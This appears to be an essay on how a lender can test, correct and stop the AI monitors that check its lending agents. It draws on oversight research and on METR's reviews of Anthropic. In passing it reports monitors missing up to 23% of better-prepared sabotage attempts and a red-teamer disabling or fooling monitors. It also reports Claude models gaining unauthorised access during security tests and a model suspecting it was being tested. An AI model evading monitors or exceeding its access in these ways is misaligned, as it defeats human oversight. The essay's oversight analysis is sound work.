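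Researchers disagree about why people miss rare faults, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on a study of 60 people. If that claim is right, shorter shifts might help. If the main cause is instead the threshold for reporting a fault, even an attentive officer will miss more faults as they become rarer, because she has learned that her suspicions are usually mistaken.

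*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to make people miss fewer rare targets by testing seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered known targets through the task and told people how they had done. Misses fell, but mainly for the kinds of target the researchers had planted.

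All this evidence comes from people searching images, and reading letters may be different. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which the lender's officer seldom does. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened a category as real examples became rarer. An officer who finds no faults for weeks might start to flag letters that are merely clumsy.

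### Alerts and passed cases

When the officer reviews an alert, automation bias makes her more likely to believe it, but the rarity of real faults makes her doubt it. She knows from experience that 11 alerts in 12 are false. When she reads a case the monitor passed, both automation bias and her experience lead her to expect that the letter is fine. Results from people who review alerts may therefore make reading passed cases look safer than it is.

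People who review alerts can let through more faults than the monitor does. If the lender's reviewers missed faults as often as the radiologists did in the clinic, they would release 54 of the 180 faulty cases that the monitor had correctly flagged, compared with the 20 it misses. At the 12% miss rate from the single session, they would release about 22. The lender's reviewers can often do better, since a misquoted rate is easy to confirm in the borrower's file, but a flag from the monitor doesn't guarantee that a fault will be caught.

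A monitor that misses fewer faults makes its remaining misses harder for people to find. Suppose the supplier cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%. That leaves two faults a day among the passed cases, or about one in every 99,000. An officer who reads 160 passed cases a day and recognises every fault would find one about every two and a half years, instead of one a quarter. If she overlooks 30% of the faults she reads, she would find one every three and a half years. The remaining faults are probably also more unusual, because the monitor has already caught the obvious ones.

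Fewer false alarms, by contrast, make real faults a larger share of the alerts. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and the miss rate stayed at 10%, the lender would have about 380 alerts a day, and 47% of them would be real, which is close to the share of cancers in the radiologists' single session. So improving a monitor can make its alerts easier to review while making its mistakes harder to notice.

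Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Losing the skill to judge

An officer can also lose the ability to recognise faults. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that people keep their judgement through practice, and that AI takes over the tasks they used to practise on. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may no longer notice when someone has left out a clause on purpose.

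The piece is an argument rather than a measurement. Gaube and colleagues share the worry and cite research on endoscopists' loss of skill after they began using AI. The risk is probably greater for new staff, who may never acquire the skill.

The lender needs this skill even if nobody reads routine letters any more. To measure the monitor's miss rate on refusals, someone has to determine which refusals were wrong, and a person who has not assessed a loan for five years may not be able to tell. The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. If each of the lender's 14 reviewers spent half a day a week judging cases unaided, this would take the time of about 1.4 full-time reviewers. Their verdicts would also give the lender an independent check on the monitor.

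### Examining the monitor

Studies of people who supervise coding agents come a little closer to examining a monitor. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising such an agent. The participants ran tests and reviewed the agent's work, but none of their checks could have revealed a defect that caused no visible error. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

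This failure probably carries over to monitors. Suppose the officer confirms that the monitor is running, that the number of alerts is normal and that the flagged letters look suspicious. A monitor that misses 30% of faults would pass all three checks, because none of them covers the faulty letters it failed to flag. The officer could do these checks carefully and still learn nothing about the miss rate.

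A better display may not make people more accurate supervisors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an agent had done. People found errors faster and felt more confident when the interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

The monitor's labels can also mislead the officer. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited automated detectors that classify agents' behaviour and found that some outputs were correct under the detectors' rules but gave an incomplete or misleading picture of what the agent had done. At the lender, a monitor might record that an agent "checked income" because the agent opened the income file, even though it then used last year's figure. Comparing the label with the rule won't reveal the problem, so the officer has to read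 the agent's record. The audit used artificial tasks in arithmetic and chemistry, so it gives little idea of how often this would happen at a lender.

Testing the monitor is in one respect easier than reading letters, because the officer can use planted faults to count the monitor's misses, even if she would have missed more herself. The evidence that people overlook rare things is therefore only a weak objection to having her test the monitor, though it is a strong objection to relying on her to spot faults. The evidence that people choose checks that could not reveal the problem is more worrying, because testing the monitor consists mostly of choosing the right checks.

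### Green's objection and Laux's answer

Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. Laux, and Sterz and colleagues, recount his argument that a rule demanding human oversight can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security and helping to legitimise a flawed system. A lender accused of wrongful refusals could point to the officer who monitors its system on a dashboard, and the complaint might go no further. Green wants public bodies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing and to support the proposed form of oversight with experimental evidence.

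Laux accepts much of this but still supports human oversight, and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that people can trust a government more when elections, courts and the separation of powers build in distrust of officials.

Laux derives six principles, mainly for public bodies. If the lender followed them, it would justify its oversight with evidence, change its outside auditors from time to time, and have several people decide difficult cases together. It would also limit each overseer's powers, give borrowers a way to appeal and hold overseers to account, and publish how well the oversight works.

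The principles can conflict. An auditor who expects to be replaced has less reason to please the client, but she may have to leave just as she has learned how the monitor works. Laux notes that two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and that larger groups can amplify their members' errors instead of correcting them.

Laux expects the principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against lack of competence. That limits them as an answer to Green, because most of the people in these experiments were presumably honest but failed to see the fault, and rotation and appeals would not have helped them see it. The demand for evidence, which Laux takes from Green, addresses their problem most directly. But Laux concedes that this demand is harder to apply to fairness than to safety, because people first have to agree on what a fair outcome is.

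### What a person can supply

The officer can impose an interpretation of "fairly" on the credit department or take the monitor out of service, provided the lender has given her the authority to do so and acts on her decisions.

She can also supply knowledge from outside the system. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool designed to use this knowledge. The tool breaks agents' records into single actions, groups similar ones and highlights those that are unusually common among some agents. It has no list of forbidden behaviour, so a person has to decide which patterns are a problem. At the lender, it might show that agents on one team often open the files of borrowers' former spouses. If nobody foresaw this, no rule would forbid it and no monitor would check for it, but the officer would know at once that it has to stop.

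Finally, the officer can answer for her decisions, if she really made them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Sterz and colleagues would say these overseers are right, since by their definition a person without enough power or knowledge isn't morally responsible. An officer who is given only a title and a dashboard mainly serves as someone for the lender to blame.

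The officer cannot stay constantly vigilant, so the lender should not rely on her to spot one faulty letter among 9,900. A more conscientious officer would not do much better. The officer can end the regress of supervisors only if she receives evidence of the monitor's failures without having to watch for it all day, and if she can act on that evidence.

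## How people can test, correct and stop the monitors

The head of compliance can get that evidence from routine tests run by her staff. She is responsible for the monitors, and her department defines in writing what counts as a fault. Her staff work out the correct answers for some cases without the monitors' help, then use those answers to test each monitor, and test it again whenever someone changes it. She can stop any monitor and the agents it checks, and the lender has a way to serve borrowers while they are off. Internal auditors and someone from outside the lender examine the whole arrangement.

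### An owner and a written standard

A firm can easily end up with a monitor that nobody is responsible for, such as when customer service turns on a checking feature that came with its chat software. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight doesn't happen by itself, so a firm has to assign it to particular people and train them. The lender's head of compliance already answers to the regulator for her function, so she is the natural person to take responsibility for the monitors. She needs a list of every monitor that shows which agents it covers and who can change its settings.

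The list should also show what no monitor covers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own document, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Even a monitor with excellent error rates misses everything that never reaches it. If the lender launched a mobile app whose 5,000 daily messages bypassed the monitor, about five faults a day would go out unexamined, and the number of alerts would hardly change. Comparing the number of messages sent each day with the number examined would reveal the gap at once, with almost no effort.

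The written standard needs examples of letters that pass and letters that fail. A letter that explains payment breaks on the first page might pass, while one that mentions them in small print on page four fails. Staff can test the wording before any software applies it. If two officers judge the same 50 letters separately and disagree on ten, the wording needs more work. The standard should also rank faults by harm, because missing 10% of spelling mistakes matters much less than missing 10% of wrongful refusals.

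A language model can draft the standard, and the credit department can comment on it, but the head of compliance approves it. When she changes a criterion, she records the date and the reason. Otherwise, someone may later mistake a jump in the number of faults for a change in the agents.

### Correct answers from outside the monitor

When these tests cover misquoted rates, the correct answers are in the borrowers' files. For standards that use words such as "fairly", officers have to judge the cases themselves before they see the monitor's verdict. Complaints and successful appeals supply more answers, but they arrive late and come only from borrowers who noticed a problem.

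Refusals are the hardest to check, because the lender will never learn whether most refused applicants would have repaid. An officer can still reopen a file and check right away whether the agent read the applicant's income and debts correctly and applied the lender's own lending rules. A refusal that fails either check is a fault, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. A refusal that passes both may still be a mistake if the lending rules are bad, but testing the monitor won't reveal that. The lender should therefore report a miss rate for misread files and misapplied rules, not for wrongful refusals.

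Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests. Staff identified a set of cheating examples by hand and used them to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because people searching by hand also miss some cases.

People can also use past incidents to test monitors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

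Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four known cases were a useful but small test of the wider search, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

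### Planting known faults

A firm that has too few known faults to test a monitor can create its own. Airports do this with their baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was fake after they respond. Such planted faults also give people a reason to stay alert, as in Rahman's restaurant, but with an AI monitor they only measure how well it detects faults.

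Suppose the compliance department plants 100 faulty letters and decisions among the day's 200,000 cases. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with 180 real faults. If it catches real faults as often as planted ones, those 180 are 90% of the real total, so there were 180 / 0.9 = 200 real faults and the monitor missed 20 of them.

If one day's test catches 90 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 83% to 94%, so the number of real faults missed could be anywhere between about 11 and 37. If the lender plants 100 faults every working day, after four weeks it will know the average catch rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

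The sum also relies on reviewers to count the real faults among the alerts, and they overlook some. If they recognise only 70% of the faults they read, they will confirm 126 of the 180, and the lender will estimate 140 real faults a day instead of 200. To correct for this, the lender can send the flagged plants to the reviewers without identifying them as plants. The reviewers will confirm about 63 of the 90, and 126 × 100/63 gives 200 again. The monitor missed ten plants and the reviewers missed 27, so the lender should improve the reviewing before paying for a better monitor.

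Planting test cases every day quickly shows when a monitor gets worse. A monitor with a 10% miss rate will, by chance, miss 16 or more of 100 planted cases about one day in 25. If its miss rate doubles, it will miss that many on 87% of days. A department that investigates whenever the count reaches 16 will have about ten false alarms a year, and will usually learn of a doubled miss rate within a day or two.

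Seeding takes little staff time. If each planted letter takes ten minutes to write, 100 take about 17 hours, and staff can reuse some of them. A program can write the simplest ones by changing the rate in a real letter. Reviewing the 90 extra alerts takes another four and a half hours. The main danger is that a planted letter reaches a borrower. A separate program should therefore remove the planted letters after the monitor's verdict and before posting, and someone should check that it removed all 100.

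An overnight test on a copy of the monitor carries no such risk, but it tests only the model. Only test cases planted in the live flow can reveal that the new mobile app bypasses the monitor, that somebody has changed a setting, or that reviewers are clearing alerts without reading them.

### Reading what the monitor passed

Staff can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. To find the others, they have to wait for complaints or read cases that the monitor passed.

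About one passed case in 9,900 is faulty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers must read nearly 30,000 randomly chosen cases. At three minutes each, this takes about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of one person's work. If they find no faults, the lender can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 20 a day get through, which is the number it had already estimated from the plants. To match the precision of a single batch of 100 plants, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 cases, which would take nearly 5,000 hours.

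Random reading can reveal faults that seeding cannot, though on those figures it looks like a waste of money. Suppose the lender introduces a new kind of payment holiday, its agents describe the terms wrongly in 30 letters a day, and the monitor passes all 30. None of the planted faults concern payment holidays, so the monitor still catches 90 in 100 of them, and the department still estimates 20 missed faults a day when there are now 50. A reviewer who reads 160 randomly chosen passed cases a day should find a missed fault about every 25 working days instead of every 62, and three in five of those she finds will concern the payment holiday.

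One such letter is enough for the department to search for every letter that mentions the scheme, write to the borrowers, correct the agents' instructions and add payment holidays to its list of planted faults. The department can use random reading to find new kinds of fault to plant, and seeding to measure how well the monitor catches those already on the list.

The lender can find missed faults faster by choosing some cases deliberately. Many monitors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. If half of the 20 missed faults were among the 5% of passed cases with the highest scores, about one case in 990 there would be faulty, and the lender would need about 150 hours of reading, instead of 1,500, for a 95% chance of finding one. But faults the monitor can't recognize will get low scores, so part of the sample has to stay random. The lender should also read extra cases from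 new products, new templates and recently changed agents, whatever their scores.

### Tests that flatter the monitor

The estimate of 200 real faults depends on the monitor catching planted and real faults equally often. If the planted faults are too easy, the monitor might catch 99 out of 100 of them but only 90% of real faults. The lender would then calculate that there are 182 real faults a day and the monitor misses two, when there are actually 200 and it misses 20.

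The choice of test cases can matter even more. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that in a study by AISI, the same monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of sabotage attempts in a standard test and up to 23% once the researchers had prepared the attempts better. The lender's agents probably aren't trying to get past its monitor, so its miss rate should vary less between tests. But a single miss rate means little unless the department also says which faults it planted.

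The best planted errors are close copies of real faults that came to light through complaints, appeals or random reading. For example, someone takes a genuine letter and changes only one figure, from 8.9% to 7.9%. This also makes the planted errors harder to recognise, which matters because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one government evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A planted error is less conspicuous among 200,000 real cases than in a separate test.

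A firm can also ask a person to try to defeat its monitors. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately. Such an exercise can expose a weakness that no list of planted letters tests for, but it does not produce a miss rate.

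### Changes to the monitor and around it

Test results hold only for the version tested, so the lender should number every version of the monitor and record who approved it, why, and how it did on the tests before going live. The monitor's instructions count as part of the version, and nobody in the credit or customer service departments should be able to edit them. The contract with the supplier also needs to require notice of each update and continued access to the old version while the lender tests the new one.

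Comparing two versions of a monitor is easier than measuring either one. The lender runs both on the same day's cases and reads only the cases where they disagree, because the versions make the same mistakes on all the rest. If they disagree on 800 cases, reading them takes 40 hours. If the new version catches 15 faults that the old one missed and misses six that the old one caught, it catches nine more faults a day. The comparison does not show how many faults both versions miss, so the lender still needs to use planted faults and read cases at random.

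The monitor may also need new tests when it hasn't changed. If the lender moves its agents to a new model, they may make kinds of mistakes the monitor has never had to catch. Retesting is becoming more pressing because, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening in the most advanced models, some faster than they had expected.

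Changes in how people use a system don't appear in a version log. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, argues that a system's role can change unnoticed while its approval and documents stay in order. In one of her examples, a firm adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. In another, a tool meant to support decisions ends up making them, because the people around it defer to it and sign off as a formality.

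Something similar could easily happen at the lender. The head of compliance approved the monitor to pick out letters for her reviewers. Two years later, the credit department treats a pass as permission to lend, and the collections team uses the monitor's scores to decide which borrowers to call first. The monitor still catches 90 plants in 100, every update has the right signature, and an auditor finds nothing wrong with the process. But nobody has tested whether the scores are a fair way to choose whom to call.

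Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk, as when the firm approved it. She wants boards to ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and to treat major updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reconsider approval. At the lender, someone in compliance could do much of this by asking each department once a quarter what it uses the monitor's output for. Departments may not admit to uses they know are improper, so it would also help to check which programs read the monitor's output.

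### Stopping the monitor and carrying on without it

When the lender stops the monitor, it can let the agents keep working or stop them too. If they keep working, all 200 daily faults reach borrowers instead of 20. If they stop, no faults reach anyone, but 200,000 decisions and messages wait. The lender has to choose for each kind of case in advance, because the software will do one or the other when the monitor fails at two in the morning. For example, a reminder of a branch's opening hours can go out unchecked, while a loan refusal can wait.

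The head of compliance also needs powers narrower than halting the whole business. She should be able to hold a single letter, suspend one type of decision, take one agent out of service or restore the monitor's previous version. People hesitate to stop everything over a suspicion, so narrower powers make it easier to act early. She should not need the credit department's consent to use any of them, and her deputies need the same powers when she is away. The rules for restarting can be stricter than those for stopping. The lender might let any compliance officer suspend refusals, but require a successful test and the head's signature before refusals resume.

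Written triggers help because it is easy to justify waiting one more day. The department could investigate when the monitor misses 16 of 100 planted cases, and suspend refusals automatically when it misses 25. A monitor with a 10% miss rate would almost never miss 25 by chance. Reviewers should also be able to act before a trigger is reached, since a single terrible letter may be good reason to stop the agent that wrote it, whatever the monitor's miss rate.

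After a stop, the lender has to correct the mistakes that got through, and how much work that takes depends on how often it tests the monitor. If the monitor passed yesterday's test and failed today's, most of the doubtful cases come from a single day. With monthly tests, there could be four million doubtful cases. A repaired monitor can reread them overnight, but people still have to read what it flags and write to the borrowers.

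The lender also has to keep working in the meantime. Its 14 reviewers can check 2,240 cases a day, about 1% of the normal volume, so it can't go back to checking every case by hand. Suppose 150,000 of the daily cases are routine messages it can send from fixed templates without AI, 45,000 can wait, and 5,000 can't, such as requests from borrowers who will miss a payment tomorrow. Checking those 5,000 takes about 32 people, so the lender needs 18 more trained staff it can borrow from other departments. This would work for a few days but not for a month, because the cases that can wait pile up at 45,000 a day. A longer failure would require a second supplier, an older monitor or less lending.

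Staff who take over from a failed AI need practice as well as training. Gaube and colleagues describe this role as the least demanding of three forms of oversight, but even it requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely. The lender can test its staff with a drill, switching off the monitor and the agents for one product for a morning and counting how many urgent cases staff handle correctly. The Financial Stability Board includes business continuity in its sound practices for firms that buy AI from suppliers. A serious outage at the supplier may well come when other lenders need the same backup.

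### Internal audit

The compliance department now runs the monitor, writes the tests and reports the results, so it has reasons to choose easy plants and explain away poor results. Internal auditors should therefore write some plants and keep them secret from compliance. If the monitor catches 90 of the department's 100 plants but only 70 of the auditors' 100, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Probably the department's plants are too easy, or the auditors have found a kind of fault that the department overlooked.

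Auditors can check most of the remaining work by sampling. They can rejudge some of the cases that officers used as ground truth, compare the running version of the monitor with the approved one, and confirm that the "random" sample was random. They should also test the stop button by pressing it, after warning the people it affects. They can look for days when a trigger should have led to a stop and didn't. This work requires judgement but covers few cases, so the auditors do not need a monitor as large as the one they are auditing.

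### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders can find problems that a firm's own auditors also have or would rather not report. How much they can establish depends on their access, and METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 involved several levels of access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models (the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) is low. It describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI, how it evaluates the monitors, and where they fall short. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

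In October, METR published its review of that part of the document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed none, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

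METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in it would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

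So METR endorsed the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, which affects how long the conclusion will hold. Similarly, an auditor might call the lender's agents safe because they can lend no more than $500, but that judgement would no longer hold once the lender raised the limit. METR could tell from the monitored company's document alone that the evidence for the monitoring was weak, but it could not use that document to measure how often the monitors fail.

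METR has had better access at other times. For its March review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) also received passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment at four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

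The first large product of closer access was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not about its monitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work inside the company lasted eleven weeks and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. They conducted some fifteen interviews, and METR accepted no payment. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

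Readers could not check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose the removals. That is a reasonable compromise if readers trust METR, but it again raises the regress argument's question of who checks the checker.

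Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably have required METR to stand aside. The strongest objection is the lack of authority, since METR can publish a finding but can't order Anthropic to fix a monitor or stop a model.

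Even so, the work has had some effect. Preparing transcripts for METR to review led Anthropic to find the ones that its first search had missed, and the fourth incident came to light before METR had reviewed them.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI developers, because they do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. The lender can make such claims, at least about simple faults. For example, an outside auditor could use a fresh batch of planted letters to test in a day whether the monitor catches 90% of letters with a misquoted rate. The auditor could not test a claim as vague as "the monitor keeps customers safe" this way.

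### What the rules on outside checks would supply

Lawmakers and companies have started to set rules for such checks at AI developers. These rules would not cover the lender, which buys its models and answers to financial regulators, but each includes part of the same arrangement.

Under SB 315, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law makes the outside check compulsory, so a developer can't end it after a bad result. But a yearly audit can't replace frequent tests. If the lender's miss rate doubled just after an audit and nobody tested the monitor until the next one, about 5,000 extra faults would reach borrowers.

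The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) focuses more on oversight within the company. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about serious risks. Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate. The code suggests giving that job to someone such as a chief audit executive, with support from internal auditors and, where appropriate, from outside the company. It leaves much of the testing to the company.

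Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. His September 2026 essay, which Gyges quotes, committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require evaluators inside the leading developers, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training.

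Evaluators on the premises could do things that METR could not do in its October review, such as planting faults, reading cases that the monitors passed and checking which version is running. If the law required their access, the company could no longer withdraw it at will, which would answer part of Gyges's objection. Amodei's September essay compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank supervisors also have legal powers. The November plan gives the government the power to stop the training of new models, but someone would still need day-to-day authority to switch off a faulty monitor or an agent already at work.
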